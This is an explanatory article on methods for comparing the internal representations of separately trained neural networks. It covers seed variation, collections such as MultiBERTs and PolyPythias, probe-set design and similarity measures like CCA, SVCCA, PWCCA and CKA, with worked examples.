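# Comparing the internal representations of many independently trained neural networks

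## What is compared, and why one network is not enough

Machine learning researchers compare the internal representations of neural networks by training or collecting several networks, running the same inputs through each, and measuring how similarly the networks process those inputs.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Runs that start from different random weights end at different weights, but the resulting networks usually perform about equally well. When Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design for *Convergent Learning* (2015), all four accuracies fell between 58.6 and 58.9 percent. Similar accuracy does not show whether the four networks reached their answers by the same internal steps.

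### From a layer to a table

A network computes in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. One unit, or neuron, computes each number in the new list. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, the nonlinearity. The result is the unit's activation for that input. A common nonlinearity is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The first layer takes the raw input, such as pixel values, and each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it. The last layer gives the answer, such as one score for each class of object.

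Recording the activations of a layer of p units on n inputs gives a table with n rows and p columns. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one input, and each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines this table as the layer's representation.

A full description of a unit would list its output for every possible input. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) point out that this list would be impossible to compile and would mostly cover random data of no interest, so they describe a unit by its outputs on a finite set of inputs from a real dataset. The probe set is the set of inputs given to every network in a comparison. The result of the comparison depends on the probe set, because two layers that respond alike to photographs of animals may respond quite differently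 to photographs of text.

In convolutional networks, the standard older design for images, each unit (usually called a "channel") applies the same weights at every position of the image and so produces a grid of activations. The first layer of the networks in *Convergent Learning* has 96 channels with 55 by 55 positions each, or 290,400 numbers per image. Researchers therefore also have to decide how to enter these grids in the table. Some average each grid to a single number, while others treat each position as an additional row or as a separate column.

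### Why two tables cannot be subtracted

If two networks receive the same probe set in the same order, row 12 of both tables corresponds to the same input. Columns in the same position need not match. For example, suppose a small network takes two numbers, a and b. Its first hidden unit computes ReLU(a − b), its second computes ReLU(b − a), and the output adds them to give the distance between a and b. A second network with the same two units in the opposite order gives the same output, but its first column matches the first network's second column.

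| Input (a, b) | Network 1, unit 1 | Network 1, unit 2 | Network 2, unit 1 | Network 2, unit 2 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 4) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting one table from the other leaves differences of 2 and 3 in the first two rows, although the two networks compute the same function.

The same holds for a hidden layer of any size, and *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the short proof. The network is f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ holds the weights into the hidden units, W₂ holds the weights out of them, and σ is the nonlinearity. A permutation matrix P reorders a list. Replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ reorders the hidden units and keeps each outgoing weight with its unit. Because σ acts on each number separately, σ(PW₁x) equals Pσ(W₁x). The new network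 therefore computes W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x), which equals W₂σ(W₁x) because PᵀP is the identity. Researchers call this property permutation symmetry. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) explains that it also applies to each hidden layer of a deeper network and to the channels of convolutional networks.

A layer of p units has p! possible orders, or about 10¹⁵⁰ for 96 channels. Ordinary training favours none of them, so unit 7 of one network has no fixed counterpart in another. The output layer is the exception because each of its units corresponds to a named class, so researchers can compare outputs directly.

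Subtraction can mislead even when the units are paired correctly. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doubles the values in that unit's column but leaves the network's output unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) lists this scaling symmetry alongside the permutation symmetry.

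Separately trained networks may not contain the same units, even in a different order. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on a toy problem and plotted the most active units of each. The curves looked unrelated. When they combined each network's units in suitable proportions, the resulting curves were nearly identical apart from their sign. So a comparison needs a similarity measure, a rule that turns two tables into one number and is unaffected by differences that do not matter. Researchers disagree about which differences those are, and a good part of the literature addresses this question.

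### What the seed decides

A seed is the arbitrary number that starts a computer's random number generator. In a training run, it fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues repeatedly trained language models of the openly released Pythia family with new seeds, keeping the architecture, text collection and training settings the same. Each seed also divided the same text differently, because their software shuffled the documents before packing them into sequences of about two thousand tokens (pieces of words).

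The choice of random seed is arbitrary, and the training procedure does not determine any property that changes with it. A researcher who has examined only one network cannot tell which of its properties depend on the seed.

Final accuracy, the crudest measure of how much networks differ, varies little between training runs. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, and only two of the fifty had final accuracies far from the rest. Training error had spiked in both. Individual answers were less stable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, runs of the same size agreed at only about 0.5 by the end of training.

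*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives a starker case. Yang and Park trained 278 small language-model-style networks that differed only in seed. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared as a code without coordinates, so a network could learn the map only from these relations. All 278 networks finished with training errors within five percent of one another. Each network was then trained further on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that join pairs of cities. The training examples for this task never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the test did. Test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Of the 278 networks, 216 scored in the range that Yang and Park count as no generalization, and only 15 reached 0.30.

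A laboratory that trained just one of these networks would, in nearly four cases out of five, have concluded that this kind of training does not prepare a network for the task. In a few cases it would have concluded the opposite. The usual checks would not have revealed the problem, because training error predicted success only weakly and most networks did well on new unmixed examples. The median score on these was 0.89, and networks that failed the mixed test did as well on them as networks that passed.

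Yang and Park also traced the difference to the representation. They trained two poor networks to reproduce the fifth-layer activations of a good one, and accuracy on the mixed test rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When they trained them to reproduce the good network's outputs instead, accuracy stayed in the failing range. These were six-layer networks in an artificial world, and the test was demanding, so the size of the spread may not hold in other settings. Copying representations also transferred ability in two Pythia models, but only when the representations came from deep layers.

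A seed controls a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Yang and Park tested whether either one alone explains a run's score by pairing the starting weights of ten runs with one another's data orders. A run's original score predicted neither how its starting weights did with other orders nor how its order did with other starting weights. Order alone can still affect the result, however. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, started pairs of small digit-recognition networks from identical weights. One of each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 first and the other 5 to 9 first, and both then received the same long final training. In sixteen of the twenty pairs, the two networks ended up within 0.2 percentage points of each other in accuracy. They still disagreed on about 3 percent of the test images, and their representations scored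 0.86 on average on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. This is evidence that order can matter, but reversing whole tasks is a much harsher change than reshuffling examples, so the experiment gives little indication of how much an ordinary change of seed matters.

### One network as a sample

Measuring one network gives a value but doesn't show how much that value varies between networks. Researchers therefore study several networks, as other sciences do when their subjects vary. A population of networks is a set of trained networks that a researcher treats as a sample from all the networks that the same training procedure could have produced.

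*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) applies this reasoning to interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its parts. Much of that work examines one network in detail. *Position* (2026), which urges the study of training itself, makes the same criticism of research on circuits, groups of parts that together produce some behaviour. It argues that researchers who find a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small typically do not know whether it also exists in the next larger model or in GPT-2 Small trained with another seed.

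Trott's own test case shows that a finding can hold across networks in one respect but not in another. Language models contain attention heads, components that determine how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. Some heads put most of their weight on the token immediately before. Trott looked for such heads in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. They emerged at about the same point in training in all of them, after roughly a thousand steps. Their layer was less consistent, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. The early emergence of these heads is therefore a finding about the population, but their location in layer 3 may be true of only one network. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) reports that the layer of the heads that help a model tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word also varied with the seed.

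Trott considers the objection that nobody would need to extrapolate from old networks if automatic tools could dissect any new one on demand. Trott replies that the tools would produce many separate descriptions, and someone would still have to say in what respect two of the networks are the same.

A comparison can show whether an interpretation of one network holds for others. It can also show which layers correspond. If one network has ten layers and another has thirty, it is not at all obvious which of the thirty corresponds to layer 5 of the first. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) focuses on this question and on how similar representations are across seeds and across datasets. Comparisons also show which aspects of a representation are determined by training and which can vary, and this has practical uses. Li and colleagues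 suggested that networks with the same features in a different order might be averaged after their units are matched, and that networks with different features might work better combined than alone.

### Two expectations

Li and colleagues asked whether separately trained networks learn "radically different sets of features" that happen to perform similarly, or show "convergent learning", in which each network learns largely the same features.

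If only a few solutions work well on new inputs, successful networks trained on the same data for the same task should end up similar. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) supports this argument with the finding that networks trained on correct image labels were more alike in their later layers than networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only be memorized. Google Research's summary of the result, *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018), suggests that there are more ways to memorize a dataset than to learn something general from it. For language models, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes one seed in detail and checks three more. All four had very similar large-scale internal structure, with some differences in how one part of it developed.

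One reason to expect networks to diverge internally is that the training objective usually depends only on outputs, so the layers in between can do anything that leads to the right output. Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Matching outputs, however, don't imply that the earlier layers match. Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that generalized well, though more similar to each other than memorizing networks were, still differed substantially in their later layers.

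Both expectations can be true if they are about different things. Mutlu trained simple new classifiers on the activations of each network in a pair, and with 500 labelled examples per digit the two classifiers did almost equally well. The networks' geometry differed, but information about the digits was equally easy to read out. Much of the disagreement in this field is over whether "the same representation" should mean the same geometry or equally accessible information.

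Much research depends on whether independently trained networks converge on similar representations. Trott quotes a 2020 passage in which Olah and colleagues imagined that strong convergence would permit a "periodic table of visual features", a catalogue that would hold across networks. If convergence mostly failed, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these did not change every year.

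### A short history

Kornblith and colleagues trace the comparison of network representations to work by Laakso and Cottrell in 2000. They also draw on neuroscience, where researchers had long compared patterns of brain activity across individuals and species. The modern series of studies begins in 2015 with Li and colleagues, who matched networks unit by unit. In 2017 Raghu and colleagues compared whole layers using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which searches for the combinations of units that correlate best between two networks. Morcos and colleagues refined the method a year later by giving more weight to the combinations that account for more of the layer's activity. In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues showed that measures as permissive as CCA cannot tell representations apart once a layer has as many units as there are inputs. They proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), which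 compares the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. In 2020 Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, treated networks that differed only in their starting weights much as neuroscientists treat individual brains, and reported substantial differences between them.

Researchers then began comparing networks that differed in design and training data, not only in seed. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks grow more alike as they get larger, even when one handles images and another text, because they all approach a common statistical model of reality. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, replied that the usual similarity scores rise with layer width and with the number of layer pairs searched, even for unrelated representations.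 After they corrected for chance, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on this result to argue on philosophical grounds that, without a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, the hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for a shared picture of the world.

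## Choosing the networks and the inputs

A similarity score depends on which networks a researcher compares and which inputs those networks receive, so both choices come before the choice of measure.

### What varies between the networks

Networks can differ in their starting weights, the order of their training data, the training sample, the architecture, and the objective, which is the quantity that training optimizes. If two groups of networks differ in only one of these factors, a researcher can attribute a systematic difference in their representations to that factor. If they differ in two, the researcher can't tell from the comparison which one is responsible.

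Crossing two factors means training a network for every combination of them. For example, three sets of starting weights and three data orders give nine networks. Averaging over the orders shows the effect of the weights, and vice versa. The remaining variation shows whether some weights do well only with some orders. Varying one factor at a time requires fewer networks but misses such combinations. Yang and Park used a crossed design when they exchanged starting weights and data orders, as described above.

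Changing the seed may not change the order of the training data, which is easy to overlook. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed set the starting weights but not the shuffling of the data, so all three runs in each group saw the same batches in the same order. The paper calls the spread between runs a lower bound on the full variation, which is plausible, but leaves a rerun with reshuffled data for later work. *TokSuite* (2025) deliberately kept the data order fixed when it trained two extra models from new starting weights.

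A mislabelled collection is harder to notice. The PolyPythias collection includes extra 160-million-parameter models meant to separate the effects of starting weights and data order. The "weight-seed" models should differ from the original Pythia model only in starting weights, and the "data-seed" models only in data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked this using the models' weights. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token. The lists for padding entries, which never occur in the text, only shrink during training, so they still reveal the starting weights. The data order can be inferred from which rare tokens had not yet appeared in training at a given checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training). The data-seed models did share the original's starting weights, but the weight-seed models shared both its starting weights and its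 data order. The weight-seed models' final weights were still about as far from the original's as the data-seed models' were, so some other disturbance must have separated the runs.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used the same kind of variants and tentatively concluded that data order matters somewhat more than starting weights. If its weight-seed models were the mislabelled ones, the comparison never varied the starting weights.

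The effect of changing the training sample is hard to isolate because two collections of text differ in many ways. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) changed a single property. They resumed training four of their language models from a point 21 billion tokens before the end, using the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. The models then chose stereotyped pronouns less often on a test of gender and occupation, and only the replaced pronouns could explain the difference.

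Networks that differ in architecture usually differ in other ways too. The eight sizes of Pythia model were all trained on the same text in the same order, but the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, falls from 0.001 for the smallest to 0.00012 for the largest.

The training objective is the hardest factor to isolate. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks of identical design on an artificial language. One learned to predict the next token and another to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The distances between the two networks' representations of the same inputs correlated at only about 0.08 in both hidden layers. They caution that the second objective also required different training inputs and correct answers, so the objective was not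 the only difference. This correlation also needs to be compared with the correlation between two next-token networks trained from different seeds. If that were also low, the objective would explain little of the difference. A study that compares conditions therefore needs several seeds in each.

### How many networks

N networks give N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 networks give 45 pairs and 25 give 300. The pairs are not independent observations, because each network takes part in N − 1 of them. Adding networks makes a sample more informative, but training cost limits how many a laboratory can add.

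Biderman and colleagues considered training Pythia with several random seeds but decided against it. They estimated that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars in computing. Large models account for most of the cost. Training every size once took 136,070 A100 GPU-hours, including 72,300 for the 12-billion-parameter model. The 410-million-parameter model took 2,540, so training it with 25 seeds would cost less than training the largest model once.

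The number of seeds needed depends on how much the quantity of interest varies between them. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether language models benefit from a first phase of training on artificial symbol sequences. It used single runs for most settings and three seeds for the most important one. Across the three seeds, the average gain on practical tasks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a test of grammar, the change ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, and the models without the extra phase differed from one another by 1.6 points. Three seeds were therefore enough for the practical tasks, but not to tell whether the extra phase raised or lowered grammar scores.

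### Ready-made collections

Most researchers can't afford to train many language models, so they use collections that others have released. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT-Base, a 12-layer Google language model that fills in missing words. The copies differ in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Five of the runs also come with 28 intermediate checkpoints each. Researchers can use such a collection for paired experiments, in which they apply a change to every network and compare each one with its unchanged version. Both versions come from the same random seed, so the seed's peculiarities affect both sides of the comparison.

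The original BERT can't simply serve as a 26th copy, because its exact training data was no longer available and Sellam and colleagues also changed some training settings. It scored within the range of the 25 new copies on most tasks, but above all of them on one and below all of them on another. The differences on those two tasks may not be due to chance alone.

PolyPythias (van der Wal et al.) adds 45 runs to the Pythia family, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the originals, there are ten runs per size. Every run has 154 checkpoints over 143,000 training steps. Each main seed changes both the starting weights and the contents of the batches, so comparing these runs measures how much networks vary but can't separate the effects of the two factors.

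Van der Wal and colleagues measured stability in behaviour, representations and parameters. For behaviour, they tracked accuracy on multiple-choice tests and how often each run gave the same answers as the original seed. Agreement on individual answers peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the networks still performed poorly, then fell to the moderate final level reported above. They suspect that the early networks all picked the same wrong default answer, so agreement between networks may not reflect anything useful they have learned.

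They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property such as part of speech or sentiment from a network's activations. For each of seven such tasks, they recorded how accurate the probe was, how compactly it could describe the answers, and how far it rotated from one checkpoint to the next. All three measures changed in similar ways across seeds, and the information mostly became readable between training steps 1,000 and 10,000. This is good evidence that the same information becomes equally accessible in each run, but it doesn't show that the runs have matching geometry, because the rotation measure compares each run only with its own earlier checkpoints.

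They summarized the weights of every checkpoint by statistics such as average size and variance. A hidden Markov model, which sorts a sequence of observations into a few recurring states, then assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. Nearly all runs passed through the states in order, and runs of the same size usually changed state at about the same step.

The exceptions were the two outlying runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. Their final accuracies were more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size, and both runs skipped one of the five states and later returned to an earlier one. Their weights departed from the usual course long before their test scores dropped. This has limited value as an early warning, though, because the states predicted final performance reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

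Researchers should look for failed runs before averaging. If two of ten runs failed, 17 of the 45 pairwise comparisons include a failed run. A failed run affects a small sample even more. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* used three seeds at this size, including the faulty seed 3, which gave qualitatively different results. Removing failed runs is defensible, but the average then describes only successful runs, even though the training procedure sometimes produces failures. Researchers should therefore report results with and without the failed runs.

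Van der Wal and colleagues also list a public set of ten GPT-2 runs, and ten 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models whose checkpoints are not public. None of the public sets they compare includes a model with more than 410 million parameters, so the evidence these sets give about seeds comes from small models.

### The probe set

The probe set needs many more inputs than the layer has units. With fewer inputs than units, permissive measures such as CCA fail because weighted sums of one network's units can usually reproduce every column of the other network's table exactly. Many other measures also rise with layer width, as a later section discusses. A layer of BERT-Base has 768 units and a layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia has 1,024, so a thousand sentences with one row each would be too few for Pythia. Giving every token its own row produces more rows, but tokens from the same sentence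 resemble one another, so they add less information than the same number of rows from separate sentences.

Class balance matters because many measures work on pairs of inputs. Suppose 1,000 images cover ten classes. With 100 images per class, about 10 percent of all pairs contain two images of the same class. If one class has 910 images and the others have ten each, pairs within that one class make up 83 percent of all pairs, and the score mostly reflects how the networks arrange that class.

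The source of the inputs affects the score too. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) added increasing amounts of noise to the weights of an image classifier. A copy with less noise should always score as more similar to the original. They tested whether it did with CKA, which compares tables of similarities between inputs. CKA reliably told neighbouring noise levels apart in 65 percent of cases when they used different inputs of one kind, but in only 18 percent when they varied the inputs across 19 kinds of image corruption. A researcher who wants to know what networks share in ordinary use should therefore take new inputs of the same kind as the training data, and treat unfamiliar kinds as separate probe sets. With PolyPythias, the researcher should also check that the inputs are new to every seed. The Pythia runs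 stopped before they had used all of the available text, so a passage missing from one seed's training data may have been in another's.

Probe inputs also resemble one another before any network processes them. Two pictures of blue sky have similar pixels, and almost any first layer will give them similar activations. Cui and colleagues demonstrated this with 20 small photographs. They made two effectively random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one, and CKA between the first layers of these two networks was 0.99. CKA was lower, at 0.95, between the first layers of the trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images, although those two should have far more in common.

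Their correction uses regression. Let K be a network's table of similarities between all pairs of inputs, and K⁰ the same table computed from the raw inputs. They find the number α for which αK⁰ fits K best, and keep the remainder:

dK = K − αK⁰

They then compare the remainders of the two networks instead of the original tables. For CKA, they also remove the negative eigenvalues from each remainder to make it a valid similarity table. In the example above, the correction lowered the score of the random pair to 0.43 and that of the related pair to 0.72, which put them in the expected order.

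A larger test compared 50 classifiers trained on small photographs with one trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, the corrected measure scored all 50 pairs above the range for random networks. Plain CKA scored either none or 28 percent of the pairs above that range, depending on how Cui and colleagues made the random networks. In the last two blocks, neither measure scored any pair above it. The correction assumes that the structure of the inputs simply adds to that of the representation, which is less plausible in deep layers. It can also remove real similarity, because two trained networks may both preserve a resemblance between inputs that their task requires. Reporting scores with and without the correction, and scores for untrained networks on the same probe set, lets readers judge how much of the similarity comes from the inputs.

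### From activations to a table

Researchers can avoid guessing which layer matters by recording all of them. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott compared Pythia's handling of ambiguous words with human judgments. In the smallest model, layer 3 fitted the judgments best, not the last layer. They chose the layer by its performance at the final checkpoint and followed it back through training. Choosing the best layer afresh at each checkpoint gave a very similar curve, with a correlation of 0.96. This was worth checking because picking the best of many layers biases scores upward.

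Networks that share a training procedure are naturally compared at the same step. But networks trained on different objectives can have learned very different amounts by the same step, so Yang and colleagues took four checkpoints from each model at comparable stages of its improvement.

Pooling combines several activations into one row. For words made of several tokens, Rivière and Trott averaged the activations over the tokens. In image networks, averaging over positions discards information about where in the image a unit responded. Giving each position its own column preserves this information but multiplies the number of columns, and therefore the number of inputs needed.

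The last step is to centre and scale the table. Cui and colleagues subtract each column's mean and divide the whole table by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This removes differences in overall size but keeps the relative sizes of the units' responses. Dividing each column by its own standard deviation would give all units equal weight, even those that barely respond, which can change which networks look alike.

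### What a report should state

For another group to repeat a comparison, the report needs to give:

- what each seed controlled, what stayed fixed, and how the researchers checked this;
- the number of networks in each condition, with the training error and final accuracy of every run;
- the rule for identifying failed runs, and the results with and without them;
- the exact probe inputs, their number and class proportions, and whether any network saw them in training;
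- the layers and checkpoints compared, and how the researchers chose them;
- the width of each layer and the pooling over tokens or positions;
- the centring, scaling and any correction for the structure of the inputs, in the order applied;
- the scores of untrained networks on the same inputs.

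## Measuring the similarity of two layers

Klabunde and colleagues survey more than thirty measures for comparing the activation tables of two layers. The measures differ mainly in their invariances, the changes to a table that do not affect the score. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) describes the whole methodological debate as one about invariance, because there is no external criterion for a good score.

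### Which changes to ignore

Reordering the units is the least controversial change to ignore, since their order is arbitrary. Rotation turns all the rows together around the origin, so each new unit is a mixture of the old ones, but distances and angles between inputs stay the same. In this literature "rotation" usually includes reflections, which makes reordering a special case of it. Uniform scaling multiplies the whole table by one number. An invertible linear map is any mixing of the units that a second mixing can undo. It can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it generally changes distances and angles.

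Raghu and colleagues wanted a measure that is unaffected by any invertible linear map. The next layer of a network multiplies the table X by its weights W. For any invertible M, replacing X with XM and W with M⁻¹W leaves the product unchanged. A difference that the next layer can undo by changing its weights arguably isn't a difference in what the network represents.

Kornblith and colleagues thought that a similarity measure should not ignore stretching, because stretching affects training by gradient descent, the usual step-by-step adjustment of weights. A linear network learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a direction changes what the network learns and when. Rotations don't have this effect if the starting weights favour no direction. They also found that the directions with the largest variance look similar in networks trained from different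 seeds. A measure that ignores stretching cannot distinguish a pair of networks that match only in these directions from a pair that match only in the directions with the least variance.

Sometimes a similarity measure should not ignore even rotation. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations built so that one axis runs from "bright" to "dark". Rotating these representations would destroy the meaning of the axis.

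Three small tables show what these choices do to a score. Each has four inputs and two units.

| Input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 3) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −3) |

Layer B is layer A rotated by 45 degrees. The distances between inputs are the same in both layers, but no unit of A has a correlation above 0.71 in absolute value with any unit of B. Layer C is layer A with the activations of its second unit tripled. This changes the distances between inputs, even though each unit of C still correlates perfectly with a unit of A.

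In the formulas below, X and Y are centred tables for the same n inputs, with p and q units respectively. Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### CCA: ignoring every invertible linear map

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate as strongly as possible:

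ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v

It then finds the next best pair, under the condition that each new sum is uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same table. This continues until the narrower layer has no directions left, which gives c = min(p, q) correlations between 0 and 1. The usual score is their mean:

CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_c) / c

Some researchers average the squares instead.

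No search is necessary in practice. The computation first replaces the columns of X with uncorrelated columns of length 1 that span the same space, Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), and does the same for Y. The singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y are the canonical correlations. (Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main perpendicular directions.)

For A and C, the first step rescales every column to length 1, so tripling a unit makes no difference. Q_A and Q_C are therefore identical, both correlations are 1, and CCA is 1. For A and B, Q_AᵀQ_B is the rotation by 45 degrees. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so both singular values are again 1.

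CCA is therefore well suited to testing whether two layers make the same information available to a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the units. If all the correlations are 1 and the layers have the same number of independent directions, a linear readout from either layer can exactly reproduce any linear readout from the other. But the readout may need very large weights to pick up a direction with little variance, and CCA does not account for this.

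### SVCCA and PWCCA

A plain mean gives the same weight to a direction that barely varies as to one that dominates the layer. Raghu and colleagues found that a network relies mostly on a few directions. In an image classifier with a layer of 512 units, keeping only the 25 leading directions gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping the whole layer, without further training. They regarded many of the low-variance directions as noise and proposed removing them before comparing layers.

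Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), the method of Raghu and colleagues, first applies a singular value decomposition to each table and keeps the highest-variance directions that together account for 99 percent of the total variance. It then compares the remaining directions using ordinary CCA. For convolutional layers, Raghu and colleagues treat each image position as an extra row when they compare the same layer in two networks. When they compare different layers, they treat each position as an extra column because the positions don't correspond.

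Because of the cut-off, a linear map can change the SVCCA score, since stretching can change which directions are kept. Suppose one network's table is A with the second unit multiplied by ten, and another's is A with the first unit multiplied by ten. CCA between them is 1. But in each table the enlarged unit accounts for 99.01 percent of the variance, so SVCCA keeps only that unit. The two remaining units are uncorrelated, so the SVCCA score is 0. This is an extreme case, but the threshold can affect the score a great deal whenever a direction lies near it.

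Morcos and colleagues weighted directions instead of removing them. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had settled. The 100 directions that stabilized early stayed stable, while the 100 least stable kept drifting. They concluded that the drifting directions were probably noise, so a plain mean of the correlations tends to underestimate similarity.

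Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives each correlation a weight according to how much of the original layer its direction accounts for:

PWCCA(X, Y) = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

Here hᵢ is the i-th canonical direction in X, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. In an artificial test with known shared and unshared parts, Morcos and colleagues found that the plain mean fell as the unshared part grew. PWCCA was largely unaffected, and SVCCA fell less than the plain mean but more than PWCCA.

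Both methods give 1 for A and C, because every canonical correlation is 1 and so is any weighted average of them. The weights matter when only some directions are shared. In a fourth table, E, the first unit copies the second unit of A, and the second unit has the values 1, 1, −1, −1, which are uncorrelated with everything in A. The canonical correlations between A and E are 1 and 0, so both CCA and PWCCA give 0.5. The correlations between C and E are the same, but the shared unit has three times the weight of the other, so PWCCA rises to 0.75. PWCCA is also asymmetric, and taking the weights from E instead of C gives a score of 0.41.

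PWCCA therefore isn't invariant to linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues list it as not invariant even to rotation, because its weights use the absolute values of inner products. They show that squaring both those products and the correlations turns PWCCA into the share of the variance in X that a linear regression on Y explains.

### Why CCA fails in wide layers

More fundamentally, Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure completely invariant to linear maps is useless once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs.

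Let X and Y be tables with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of p units, where p is at least n and the rows of each table are linearly independent. Extend X to a square, invertible matrix X′ by adding p − n linearly independent rows that are perpendicular to the existing ones. Extend Y in the same way to get Y′. The matrix M = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and X′M = Y′. The first n rows of this equation are XM = Y.

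So an invertible linear map always turns X into Y. A measure s that ignores such maps must give

s(X, Z) = s(XM, Z) = s(Y, Z)

for any third table Z. The proof uses nothing about X and Y except their shape and the independence of their rows. A trained layer, an untrained layer and a table of random numbers would all receive the same score against Z.

Centring makes the limit slightly stricter because it removes one dimension from the space of possible columns. With four inputs, centred columns span at most three dimensions. If A and another table each had three independent units, CCA between them would be 1 whatever the units computed.

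One solution is to use more inputs, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has examples, so comparing those layers would take more data than training did. Another is to discard some directions, as SVCCA does. Kornblith and colleagues instead gave up some of the invariance.

### CKA: ignoring rotation and uniform scaling

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers without matching their units. It measures how similar the inputs are to one another within each network, then compares the two sets of similarities. In linear CKA, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their rows in the network's activation matrix. The dot products for all pairs of the n inputs form an n-by-n Gram matrix, K = XXᵀ for one network and L = YYᵀ for the other.

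Linear CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

CKA multiplies the two Gram matrices entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the matrices' norms. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes this as essentially measuring the angle between the two matrices. The score runs from 0 to 1.

In A's Gram matrix, each input's dot product with itself is 1, the dot products of inputs 1 and 2 and of inputs 3 and 4 are −1, and all others are 0. C's Gram matrix is the same except that the entries for inputs 3 and 4 are nine times as large. Multiplying the matching entries of the two matrices and adding the results gives 4 × 1 + 4 × 9 = 40. The matrices' Frobenius norms are √8 ≈ 2.83 and √328 ≈ 18.11, so the linear CKA of A and C is 40 / (2.83 × 18.11) ≈ 0.78. A and B have identical Gram matrices, so their CKA is 1.

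The same number can be computed from the units. The sum in the numerator equals ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of the squared dot products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, so

Linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

This version is faster when the inputs greatly outnumber the units.

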